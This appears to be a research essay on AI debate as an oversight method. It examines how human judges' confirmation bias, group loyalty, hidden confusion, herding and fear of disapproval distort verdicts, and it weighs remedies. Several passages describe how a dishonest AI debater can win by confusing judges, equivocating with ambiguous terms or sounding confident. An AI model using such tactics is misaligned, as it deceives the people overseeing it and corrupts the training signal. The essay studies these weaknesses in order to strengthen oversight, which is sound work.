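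The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% for judges who had it and 74% for those who did not. Experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. More worryingly, research made judges more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. One judge wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others said they had found nothing to contradict it.

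Finding no contradiction is a good reason to become more confident, up to a point. Suppose that 20 minutes of research exposes four in ten of the AI's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A judge who starts at 75% confidence and finds nothing wrong should then move to 83%. But the judge should drop to zero on the wrong answers that the research exposes. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 50%, but in Study 2 it rose.

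Confirmation bias would explain the rise, and the researchers favour that explanation. Judges may have counted every claim they could verify in GPT-4's explanation as support for its conclusion. Or they may have overestimated how good their searches were, without favouring either answer. GPT-4 was also wrong on only 12 of the questions, and the easily found evidence on those 12 may be misleading. A randomly chosen group that did the same research without first seeing GPT-4's answer would have helped to separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

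The last 39 judges were offered $15 for each correct answer, but research still raised their confidence in wrong ones. The researchers caution that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or with stronger methods, such as multi-round debate.

### Which remedies help?

Both teams recorded what judges believed before hearing any arguments, so the starting point can be removed from the result. Ana's and Ben's odds both tripled, even though they voted for different answers. A laboratory could train debaters on that factor instead of the verdict, although neither team tried this. Doing so would discard whatever the judges rightly knew beforehand, and it would not correct confirmation bias, which distorts the factor itself. Writing down a first answer may also make a judge more attached to it, and neither team had a comparison group that skipped this step.

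Rahman and colleagues also balanced their judges by belief, which stops one camp from outvoting the other. They had to screen almost ten people for every judge they used. Using judges from only one camp would have made little difference to accuracy in their debates, since the two groups' final accuracy differed by no more than about two points. On questions where the camps reach different verdicts, there is no particular reason to think the midpoint between them is true. Balancing is also difficult when nearly everyone shares the belief, and competent judges of an advanced AI may nearly all expect it to be right.

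Showing both sides has better support. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment and told some students to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. This reduced the bias, but telling students to be fair and unbiased did not. The gain on the model's wrong answers in Study 1 supports the same conclusion. But readers of two opposing arguments may assume that one of them must be right. Elasky and Nakasako tested an AI judge on coding tasks in which both debaters could be wrong. When both were wrong, the judge's verdict was correct 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. They suggest that hearing two confident debaters, who could each answer the other's objections, made the judge forget its doubts about both.

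The remaining remedy is to hide which answer the AI prefers. Debate can do this because the debaters argue for assigned sides and the judge need not know what the model would have said if asked directly. Neither experiment in *Confirmation bias* compared hiding the preference with showing it. The nearest comparison is a separate group of ten people who did the research in Study 2 without AI help. They reached 73% accuracy, the same as judges who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two of them beat all 106 judges in the main experiment. This is weak evidence because the group was small and not randomly assigned, but hiding GPT-4's answer did no obvious harm.

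Hiding the preference won't help if the judge can guess it. If the question is whether an AI system is safe to deploy, every judge can guess what the system would say about itself, and many will also know which answer their employer hopes for.

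## Do judges favour their own group's side?

In the staff trip example, the judge who backs Alaska out of loyalty to their department may have no opinion about passport offices. Researchers have studied this kind of loyalty in voters and sports judges, but apparently not yet in people judging AI debates.

### Why loyalty can outweigh accuracy

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain group loyalty by comparing the consequences of two mistakes. Someone whose friends and colleagues all doubt that humans are warming the climate loses nothing by wrongly sharing that doubt, since one person's votes and purchases have no measurable effect on the climate. If they contradict the group, they may lose friends, standing or even work.

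People in this position tend to interpret evidence in ways that let them keep the belief that marks them as members of their group. Kahan and colleagues think that such identity-protective reasoning is rare, because few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans don't split into opposing groups over whether antibiotics work on bacterial infections, for example.

Judges in AI debate face similar incentives when a laboratory trains a model on thousands of verdicts. One wrong verdict hardly changes the model and costs the judge at most a small bonus, so the judge loses little by staying loyal to their department. The incentives differ on a small committee that decides whether to release a model, where a single wrong vote could do real harm, but colleagues will also remember a disloyal vote for longer.

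A loyal judge may reason their way to a sincere belief that Alaska won. Or they may see that Bali probably won and vote for Alaska anyway. In 2017 the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, without saying which was which, and asked which photograph showed more people. The answer was obvious, but 15% of Trump voters chose the emptier one, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. The people who chose it can hardly have believed their answer. None of their friends would have seen it, so some people evidently support their side even without an audience.

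Many cases fall between a sincere mistake and a false report. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) describes a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and infers that it must be high because Republicans control the White House. She isn't lying, but she could probably have guessed better if given a reason to try.

### Are more capable judges less partisan?

Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of results. Some saw results from a skin cream trial, showing how many patients' rashes had got better or worse with and without the cream. Others saw the same numbers presented as how many cities' crime rates had risen or fallen with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings at random, so some people saw results in which the ban worked and others saw results in which it failed.

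The task is harder than it looks. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives this example:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and in 84% of those without, so the cities with gun control did better. But the largest number, 223, is the count of cities with gun control where crime rose, which makes gun control seem to go with rising crime. Kahan and colleagues chose numbers for which obvious shortcuts like this give the wrong answer, and 59% of their participants got it wrong.

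People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem whatever their politics, but on the gun ban problem they did better mainly when the right answer suited their side. Among highly numerate people, those whose side the right answer favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose side it hurt. Among less numerate people the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues' explanation, which they call motivated numeracy, is that numerate people do the difficult arithmetic only when their first impression is unwelcome. If they are right, a laboratory that recruited the most capable judges for AI debate would get the most partisan verdicts on divisive questions.

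This result has not replicated well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one earlier independent replication, six failures and three mixed results. The failures found different things. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that people favoured their own side, but did not find that numerate people did so more. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people interpreted tables about masks, vaccines and other pandemic topics, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly on any topic.

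The original researchers replied that many of the failed replications had used small samples that didn't represent the American public. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested five political topics on a nationally representative sample of 2,355 people, which one of the original researchers had agreed beforehand was representative enough. Numeracy improved accuracy just as much when the right answer hurt a person's side as when it helped. On gun control, the partisan gap was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the original pattern, though the difference could be due to chance.

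Across the five topics, people were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their side. Laboratories can therefore recruit capable judges without worrying much about making partisanship worse, but they shouldn't expect those judges to be neutral.

A nine-point gap would matter most where judges are barely better than chance. If all the judges come from one side and are right 70% of the time on average, they would be right about 75% of the time when the truth suits them and 65% when it doesn't, so training would still reward honesty on both kinds of question. If they are right only 53% of the time on average, the figures fall to 58% and 48%, and training would reward the wrong answer when the truth doesn't suit them. The gap was measured in people reading tables, and it could be larger or smaller in a debate.

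### Loyalty or different starting points?

A partisan gap can also appear without any loyalty. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this objection in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019), as did Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). Experimenters can randomly assign the table people see, but not the party they belong to. Members of different parties start with different beliefs and trust different sources, so they can disagree honestly, as Ana and Ben did.

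Suppose Clara believes that gun bans reduce crime, and expects 80% of studies to show this. She reads a table that seems to show the opposite, but she knows that she reads such tables correctly only 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the table really shows a reduction in crime is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

Clara should answer that the ban reduced crime, against her own reading of the table, even if she has never cared about politics. She has no expectation either way about the skin cream, so she goes with her reading there.

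The same objection applies to motivated numeracy, even where it replicates. If numerate people recheck only the tables that surprise them, as a careful accountant rechecks a total that looks wrong, they would produce Kahan and colleagues' pattern without wanting either side to win. Druckman and McGrath similarly argue that rejecting a study isn't necessarily a sign of bias if the person sincerely thinks the organisation behind it is unreliable.

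Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate loyalty from belief by measuring people's beliefs beforehand. Accounting for those beliefs reduced the accuracy gap between welcome and unwelcome answers only from 9.3 points to 8.1. People were also 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched what they already believed. Loyalty and belief therefore both seem to matter, but survey questions measure beliefs only roughly, and any effect of belief they miss will look like loyalty.

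A cleaner design would use a group label that carries no information about who is right or whom to trust. For example, an experimenter could toss a coin in front of the judge to decide which debater will represent the judge's own department. Any advantage the label gives that debater must then be favouritism. However, a label assigned by coin toss may inspire much less loyalty than a real political party does.

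Another option is to give people a stronger reason to be accurate without trying to change their beliefs or loyalties. Offering payment for accuracy just before a question doesn't change what someone knows, so if the offer narrows the partisan gap, at least part of the gap wasn't a difference in knowledge.

### Paying partisans to be accurate

Prior and colleagues asked 618 Americans in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008 about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Among party supporters who received no incentive, 39.6% of answers were wrong in the direction that favoured their party and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a gap of 11.5 points. Paying $1 or $2 for each correct answer reduced the gap to 6.1 points.

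Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments for correct answers closed more than half of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Many partisans apparently didn't know the answer and were using the question to support their party. Judges in AI debate usually have to pick a side or give a probability, so a laboratory might learn something by also paying them a little to say they can't tell.

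These small payments reduced partisan bias far more than $130 reduced the reasoning errors that Enke and colleagues studied. This is what we would expect if many partisans were misreporting their beliefs or not trying very hard. Prior and colleagues' data on political knowledge also fit this explanation. The best-informed partisans gave the most biased answers without incentives, but were no more biased than anyone else when they had them.

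*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans in total. The experiments tested a motive that favours accuracy and one that works against it. In the first, 462 people judged whether 16 news headlines were true. Half of the headlines suited Democrats and half suited Republicans. People who could earn up to $1 for accuracy showed 31% less partisan bias, measured as the number of headlines they believed that suited their own side minus the number they believed that suited the other.

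Nearly all of the improvement came from true headlines that suited the other side. People believed 38% of these without payment and 52% with it. Payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, even across all four experiments. If judges in AI debate behave the same way, paying them will make them fairer to an honest debater from the other side but no more suspicious of a dishonest one from their own.

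In the second experiment, Rathje and colleagues paid some of the 998 participants to pick out the headlines that their own party's supporters would like. All participants also judged whether the headlines were true. The researchers scored them by subtracting the number of false headlines they believed from the number of true ones:

| What people earned money for | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy only | 3.01 |
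| Both accuracy and predicting their party's taste | 2.42 |
| Nothing | 2.02 |
| Predicting their party's taste only | 1.78 |

Thinking about what their allies would like made people less accurate, even when they could also earn money for accuracy. The drop from 2.02 to 1.78, taken alone, could be due to chance, but the effect across all four groups is unlikely to be. Paying judges to match one another's verdicts could have a similar effect if all the judges belong to one side.

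The wording of the judge's task may also affect how much judges favour their own side. According to *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, people deciding whether to share a headline pay far more attention to whether it suits their party than to whether it is true, but they do the reverse when asked whether it is true. It therefore seems safer to ask a judge which answer is true than which debater deserves to win, although nobody has compared the two questions in AI debate.

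None of these payments perfectly separates loyalty from belief. Paid participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments spent slightly longer on each headline, and people who read more carefully need to rely less on prior beliefs. Payment could therefore make a lazy judge less partisan even if that judge had no loyalties. Participants might also have reported what they thought fact-checkers believed instead of what they believed themselves.

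To address that worry, Rathje and colleagues replaced the payment with a short text saying that most others value accuracy and that sharing false news damages one's reputation. Belief in true headlines from the other side rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% when people were paid, but overall partisan bias did not fall significantly. A plain request for accuracy did better in Prior and colleagues' 2008 survey, reducing the partisan gap from 9.9 points to 3.4, about as much as money did.

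An appeal like this costs almost nothing, which makes it attractive for AI debate. However, both research teams also promised to tell people how many answers they got right. A laboratory that doesn't have the right answers can't make that promise, and its appeal may be weaker as a result. Appeals and payments may also work less well where loyalty is strongest. Both were about half as effective when Prior and colleagues' questions mentioned President Bush by name, although that difference was not statistically significant.

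### Figure skating judges

These experiments tested members of the public who answered alone, for a few dollars at most. Winter sports offer evidence about trained judges who work together and have much more at stake.

In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz found that figure skating and ski jumping judges gave athletes from their own country higher scores than the rest of the panel did. He also found that the bias varied with the stakes and with how closely outsiders were watching. Honest taste may explain some of the bias, since a judge may prefer the style of skating taught at home, but it doesn't easily explain this variation.

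When a ski jumping judge favoured a compatriot, the other judges tended to compensate by giving that jumper lower scores. In figure skating, judges instead appeared, from their scores, to trade votes and vote in blocs. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said that her federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in return for help for a French couple in another event. She later withdrew the statement, but the International Skating Union suspended her and the head of the French federation.

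The way the sports chose their judges may explain part of the difference. In ski jumping, the international federation picked the Olympic judges and was less likely to pick biased ones, whereas in figure skating, national federations picked them and were more likely to pick biased ones. An AI company that picks the judges for a debate about its own model's safety is in much the same position as a national skating federation.

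After the 2002 scandal, the skating union stopped revealing which judge had given which score. Judges who had made a deal could no longer check that their partners had kept it, but journalists and fans could no longer identify biased judges either. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014), Zitzewitz measured how much skaters gained from having a compatriot on the panel, which is possible even when individual scores are anonymous. The advantage grew slightly after the reform. The union had changed other parts of the scoring system too, so anonymity may not have caused the increase, but it hadn't solved the problem. In 2016 the union voted to end anonymous judging.

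Skating judges lost outside scrutiny at the same time as they gained protection from pressure by their partners. In AI debate, a laboratory could try to provide that protection while keeping outside scrutiny, by hiding each verdict from the judge's colleagues but showing it to an independent auditor. This would reduce pressure from the group, but a judge who sincerely wants their own side to win would still vote for it.

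### Removing group labels

In an AI debate, judges can recognise their own group's side from the answer a debater defends, for example that gun bans work. A debater's sources and wording can also signal a group, as when it cites a newspaper that mostly Republicans read, or writes "undocumented" where its opponent writes "illegal". The judge may also know which company built the model. If both debaters are copies of the same model, the company's name doesn't favour either of them, though it could matter if the debate is about the company. It could also matter if the debaters come from rival companies and the judge works for one of them.

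Nobody seems to have measured the effect of such labels in AI debate, but Rathje and colleagues' third experiment gives some idea of what removing them might achieve. They showed 921 people the same kind of headlines, either with or without the name of the website that had published them. Removing the names made no detectable difference to partisan bias, and may have made true and false headlines harder to tell apart. Among people paid for accuracy, the average score was 2.76 with the names and 2.15 without them. Readers can learn something about a source's reliability, as well as its politics, from its name. A laboratory could replace the name with the information a judge needs, such as "a randomised trial with 3,000 patients", but somebody would have to check that the description was accurate.

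Removing labels does not prevent bias when the content still reveals the side. Kahan and colleagues' table named no newspaper, party or advocate, but the words about guns and crime were enough to divide readers. Software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend has a similar problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, note that these tools leave out race but usually include age, which is correlated with race in American criminal data. Style is difficult to neutralise for the same reason, especially if debaters learn that sounding like the judge's side helps them win.

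Debate offers one untested way around this. Because a debate narrows a large dispute to a small one, the judge may not need to know the political context of the final disagreement. Two debaters who disagree about gun control might end up disagreeing about whether 223 out of 298 is a larger share than 107 out of 128. A laboratory could send that question to a judge who doesn't know it concerns guns. But if the debaters disagree about whether the two groups of cities were similar enough to compare, the judge will need to know what the study was about.

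## Do judges hide what they do not understand?

A judge who favors neither side can still want to look competent. In the staff trip debate, the judge couldn't follow the entry rules and bluffed instead of asking Blue to explain them or admitting to being lost.

A little embarrassment can be enough to stop a judge from asking for an explanation. Suppose a confused judge has a 50% chance of picking the right answer, and an explanation would raise that to 70%. If a correct vote earns a $0.50 bonus, the explanation adds ten cents to the judge's expected bonus. A judge who would pay more than ten cents to avoid looking slow in front of colleagues won't ask for it.

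Dishonest debaters benefit especially when judges don't admit they are confused. Suppose a dishonest debater wins 20% of the debates a judge can follow, because the opponent exposes the false step. If judges guess when they can't follow a debate, the same debater wins 50% of those debates. Guessing favours neither answer, but it makes confusing arguments more successful for the dishonest debater, so training would reinforce them. A question from the judge can remove this advantage, because an honest debater can usually explain a true step, but a dishonest one has to defend a false step in plainer words.

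Judges who can't follow an argument may also go by how it sounds. AISI notes that even people without expertise can judge experts' trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. It considers it an open question whether AI models give similar signals. Debaters trained to win have an incentive to sound confident whichever side they argue, so these cues may be much less useful in AI debate.

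### The silent classroom

Miller and McFarland's *When Social Comparison Goes Awry* (1991) describes a familiar scene in which a professor pauses a lecture for questions. The students are confused but look composed, and they glance around to see how their classmates are doing. When no one raises a hand, each student concludes that the others have understood.

In 1987, Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland gave students a confusing text and let them come to the experimenter for help. Confused students who didn't go said they had been afraid of embarrassing themselves, but they thought the others had stayed away because they understood the text. In another experiment, people rated themselves higher than the average person on traits that make someone hold back around others. People underestimate how much embarrassment affects others, perhaps because they can feel only their own.

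This is an example of pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold the same view or doubt, but each wrongly thinks the others don't. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review by Miller, quotes a description that fits the classroom: "no one is certain, but everyone is certain that everyone else is certain". The review also describes an "illusion of transparency", in which people overestimate how clearly their feelings show. A student who thinks their own confusion is visible, and sees only calm faces, has one more reason to think that nobody else is lost.

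Judges can make this mistake only if they can observe one another. A crowd worker who judges alone has no calm colleagues to observe, and people who know nothing about others' reactions tend to assume that others react as they do. The risk is greater for specialists who meet to discuss a debate. Five safety researchers could approve an argument that none of them followed because each assumed the other four had followed it.

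The embarrassment may also depend on who answers the question. In *Asking a child for help*, Druian and De Paulo (1977) gave 26 students a spelling test. About half could ask a child for help, and the rest could ask an adult their own age. The researchers presented both helpers as equally good spellers. Students asked the child less often, apparently because they were embarrassed to ask a social inferior. A judge might feel the same about an AI they are supposed to be supervising. But Gale Lucas and colleagues found in 2014 that people were less afraid to disclose personal information to a virtual interviewer when they believed no human was operating it. Neither experiment involved AI debate, and they suggest opposite answers about whether judges would be more embarrassed to ask an AI than a person.

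### Judges who don't know that they are lost

Some judges will say they understand an argument when they don't, and sincerely believe that they do. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked 100 people how much they knew about 15 financial terms, three of them invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, and their actual knowledge did not explain this. A second study found the same pattern. Psychologists call this overclaiming, and it is very common. In 2014 Dunning described a study in which roughly 90% of participants claimed some knowledge of at least one of nine invented concepts.

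The link between feeling expert and overclaiming was just as strong when people were warned that some terms were fictitious. If people overclaimed only to impress the experimenter, the warning should have made self-declared experts more careful. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, concluded that overclaiming "isn't simply a question of losing face", because experts can find it hard to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

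Feeling like an expert can itself cause overclaiming. In the last experiment, an easy geography quiz made people more likely to claim they had heard of places that don't exist. A lab that trains its judges on easy debates to build their confidence might therefore make them worse at noticing when they don't understand an argument.

A fluent speaker can make the problem worse. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) describes a 1973 experiment in which an actor, introduced as "Dr. Fox", lectured on the use of mathematical game theory in medical education. The lecture consisted of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, had half an hour to ask questions. On a questionnaire afterwards, they described the lecture as clear and stimulating, and apparently none realised it was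 nonsense. However, some may have had doubts that they did not report on the questionnaire.

Armstrong then tested whether difficult writing makes research look better. He rewrote the conclusions of four management papers in simpler language without changing the content. Thirty-two business school academics rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The originals averaged 4.1 and the simple versions 3.3. Armstrong also made two of the passages harder to read, and these scored slightly lower than the originals, so the academics seem to have penalised simple writing more than they rewarded difficult writing. The study was small, and Armstrong himself called its support for the "Dr. Fox" hypothesis modest. If judges in AI debate react the same way, an honest debater who explains things simply will look less expert.

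### Copying the previous expert

Experts can also hide doubts about an argument they fully understand. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Economists call this reputational herding.

Suppose two experts judge the staff trip debate one after the other, and the laboratory later finds out which answer was right. Beforehand, Bali and Alaska are equally likely to be the right answer. Each expert is equally likely to be able or weak, and doesn't know which. Able experts form the right impression 90% of the time and weak ones 50% of the time. Two able experts always form the same impression, because they notice the same evidence and are misled by the same evidence.

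The first expert votes for Bali. The second has the impression that Alaska is right. The two impressions cancel out, so the second expert now thinks each answer has a 50% chance. If the laboratory takes both votes at face value, it will give the following probabilities that the second expert is able:

| Second expert's vote | If the vote is right | If the vote is wrong | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
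| Bali, copying the first expert | 66% | 33% | 50% |
| Alaska, following their own impression | 60% | 7% | 33% |

If both experts are wrong, they might still be competent, because evidence that misleads one competent expert also misleads the other, but an expert who is wrong alone is probably weak. The second expert therefore copies the first and votes for Bali, and the laboratory counts two opinions when it has only one. Copying protects the second expert's reputation even if the laboratory knows about it. A matching vote then reveals nothing about the second expert, whose reputation stays at 50%, while a vote for Alaska would lower it to 33% on average.

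Scharfstein and Stein thought that experts would herd only if able experts tend to make the same mistakes. In their 2000 comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that experts can herd without this assumption. If the experts' impressions are independent and conflict, the second expert is indifferent between the two answers only when they started out equally likely. If Bali had started out 60% likely to be right, the conflicting impressions would cancel out and leave the second expert at 60%, so voting for Bali would be better for their reputation.

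In that case, Bali is also the second expert's own best guess, so copying does no harm if the laboratory only wants the more likely answer. It does more harm when one mistake is much worse than the other. For example, a second expert who is 60% sure that a model is safe to release will vote "safe", but the laboratory might well have held the model back if it had known about the expert's doubts.

These models describe managers and do not measure how judges behave. They apply to AI debate if judges see earlier verdicts and care about seeming competent. A laboratory can hide the earlier verdicts, but judges may still know what a respected colleague thinks.

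### Having to explain a verdict

A laboratory could require judges to justify their verdicts in writing. This would give them a reason to think harder, but also a reason to please whoever reads the explanation. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on when accountability has each of these effects.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that having to justify a judgment makes people more self-critical mainly when they learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, and cares about how people reach their judgments rather than which answer they reach. When people know the audience's view, they tend to move towards it, which saves them from thinking the question through. When they learn that they must justify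 a judgment only after making it, they tend to defend it.

Thinking harder does not always improve judgment. In 1989 Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that people who had to justify their predictions paid more attention to both relevant and irrelevant details. If judges do the same, a debater could weaken an opponent's strong argument by surrounding it with trivia.

This research studied human judgment in other settings. For AI debate, it suggests telling judges at the start that they will have to explain their reasoning to a reader whose opinion they can't guess. Such a reader is hard to find inside a laboratory when the debate is about whether its own model is safe, so an outside reader would be a better choice. A judge who didn't follow the debate can still meet the requirement by slightly rewording the winning debater's conclusion.

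### Confusion in AI debate

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes two informal debates, with human experts standing in for the AI debaters, that show how much can depend on whether a judge's confusion comes out. The first was about whether P, the class of problems a computer can solve efficiently, is probably equal to BPP, the class it can solve efficiently, with a small chance of error, if it can also flip coins. The liar won because the layperson judging the debate had a misunderstanding that went uncorrected. The format allowed the layperson very little interaction, so the rules are a likelier explanation for the silence than embarrassment.

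Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the second debate, which was about how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability. This is the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". The judge asked what the question meant and what a quantum computer was. Later the judge wrote, "There's a lot going on here that's over my head", and asked the debaters to agree on a simple claim to focus on. The final dispute was about whether the liar's numbers broke the rule that probabilities must add up to one, which a layperson has a better chance of checking.

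The liar also tried to exploit the judge's inexperience. When the judge said the proposed algorithm seemed intuitively implausible, the liar replied that intuitions from classical physics are extremely unreliable. The judge answered that someone with a compelling argument would have offered something better. A judge worried about looking ignorant might have backed down.

The two debates were about different questions, so the second may have gone better for reasons other than what the judge asked. Irving and Askell did not intend the transcripts as data, and they didn't measure how much the judges cared about status. The second judge evidently didn't mind admitting confusion.

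Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a related problem in 2020. In their experiments with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. In the staff trip debate, suppose the trip is four weeks away and Red says, "A passport takes six weeks, so Bali is out." Red could mean the ordinary passport service or every service. The claim is true only of the ordinary service, and a faster one could leave Bali possible. When Blue questions the six weeks, Red points to the ordinary service, but when Blue questions the conclusion, Red talks as if there were no other. A judge who loses track of the two meanings may think Red has answered both objections.

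Judges in these experiments made mistakes even when they were able and motivated, so fear of looking foolish isn't necessary for the trick to work. The experiments didn't measure that fear, but it would presumably make the trick easier by discouraging judges from asking "Which service do you mean?", a question that can end it.

### Making confusion easier to admit

A laboratory could pass judges' questions to the debaters without showing colleagues who asked them. This should help judges who are afraid of their peers. But if judges can't see each other's questions, each may still think they are the only one who is confused. The laboratory could correct that by publishing a count, such as "seven of the twelve judges asked what this term means". It could also give one person the job of asking basic questions, as the judge did in the quantum computing debate, so that asking them no longer looks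 like a weakness. Judges would still have to ask good questions. AISI lists as open problems whether querying a strong model helps people tell if its answers are accurate, and which queries work best.

Judges could have the option of a standard verdict, "I cannot follow this", but they must not lose money by choosing it. If a correct vote earns a $0.50 bonus, a judge who guesses at random earns $0.25 on average, so this verdict has to pay more than $0.25. If it pays $0.30, a judge who cares only about money will choose it whenever they are less than 60% sure of their vote. A judge could also collect the $0.30 without reading anything. Requiring judges to mark the first statement they could not follow would make this a little harder.

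The laboratory also has to decide how to reward the debaters. If a verdict that the judge couldn't follow the debate counts as a draw worth half a win, a dishonest debater who wins only 20% of the debates the judge can follow still gains by confusing the judge. It would be better to make the debater who wrote the marked statement explain it again, and to strike it out if the judge still can't follow. That penalises a debater who causes confusion, but it also penalises an honest debater whose argument has no simple version. Debaters might then learn to offer simple arguments that are wrong.

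**Restatement in plain words.** Before voting, the judge could restate the question and each side's main argument, and the debaters could correct any misunderstanding. Doing this at the start might have saved the debate about P and BPP. Of these remedies, only this one is aimed at judges who wrongly think they understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain it. The study tested explanations of mechanisms, so the result may not apply to arguments, and a judge can restate a false argument perfectly and still believe it. Restating also exposes the judge's confusion, so it should be kept as private as the judge's questions.

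Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity. A debater can question a copy of the opponent that was saved earlier in the debate and knows nothing of what came later. Blue could ask a copy of Red, saved when Red made the passport claim, whether the six weeks include the expedited service. The copy can't tell which answer will be convenient later. If it says no, Blue can show that Bali is still possible. If it says yes, Blue can show that the claim is false. If Red later changes the meaning, Blue can show the judge the contradiction.

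Cross-examination is attractive when judges are worried about their status, because it can work without the judge admitting to any confusion. But the opposing debater has to know what needs clearing up. In the debate about P and BPP, cross-examining the liar would not have revealed that the layperson had misread the question.

Experimenters can restart an AI debater from a saved point but can't do the same with a person, so tests with human debaters can only approximate cross-examination. AISI notes that more recent human experiments, such as Michael and colleagues', did not use cross-examination, and it lists replicating the benefit with people as an open problem. Cross-examination also may not help against obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. The honest debater is then as confused as the judge and has no explanation to give, even if the judge is willing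 to ask for one.

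## What happens when a true answer is socially risky to endorse?

A judge can follow a debate, reach the right answer and still not give it. In the staff trip example, Blue convinced the last judge that Bali was right, but the office thought a beach resort at company expense was indecent, so the judge wrote "Alaska".

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which defines a private preference as what someone would express without social pressure and a public preference as what they convey to others. Kuran was writing about preferences, but a judge's public verdict on a question of fact can differ from their private one in the same way.

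People also lose something when they hide a view. In an earlier paper, which *Quick Take* quotes, Kuran argued that people get satisfaction from saying what they really think, and sometimes do so even when they know it will damage their reputation. A judge will therefore hide a verdict only if the expected disapproval outweighs that satisfaction and the lost bonus combined. The lost bonus is small, only 20 cents in the earlier example of a judge who is 70% sure.

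### An honest judge with something to lose

The judge in the staff trip example fears disapproval for its own sake. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that people without this fear may also hide the truth so that others will listen to them later. He describes a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. Because racists also oppose affirmative action, the policy maker will suspect her of racism if she says what she thinks, and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is mistaken.

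The staff trip can show how this works. Suppose the office manager thinks that 80% of judges are honest and 20% are freeloaders, who want a free beach holiday and vote for Bali whatever happens in the debate. Honest judges form the right view 75% of the time and, to begin with, vote for what they believe. Everyone later finds out which answer was right. If a judge voted for Bali and Bali was right, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the judge is honest:

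(0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1) = 75%.

The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Judge's vote | Manager's belief that the judge is honest, if the vote was right | If the vote was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bali | 75% | 50% |
| Alaska | 100% | 100% |

The judge's reputation started at 80%, so voting for Bali damages it even when Bali is the right answer. No freeloader would vote for Alaska, so that vote proves the judge is honest even if it is wrong. More patient freeloaders would sometimes vote for Alaska to look honest, which would make the numbers in the table less extreme. But Morris proves that as long as the votes carry any information, the suspicious answer always lowers a judge's reputation and the safe one raises it.

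With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that an honest judge, who cares only about the manager making good decisions, will be tempted to lie if the next decision matters more than about 34 times as much as this one. That ratio is unlikely in the staff trip example. It is easier to reach in AI debate, where one training verdict barely changes the model but the same judge may later advise on whether to release it.

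Morris points out that concern for reputation is certain to destroy information only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which is also when losing the information does the least harm. This is less reassuring for a laboratory that trains a model on thousands of verdicts, each unimportant on its own. The judges could hide the truth in every verdict for good reasons, and the model would learn from all of them.

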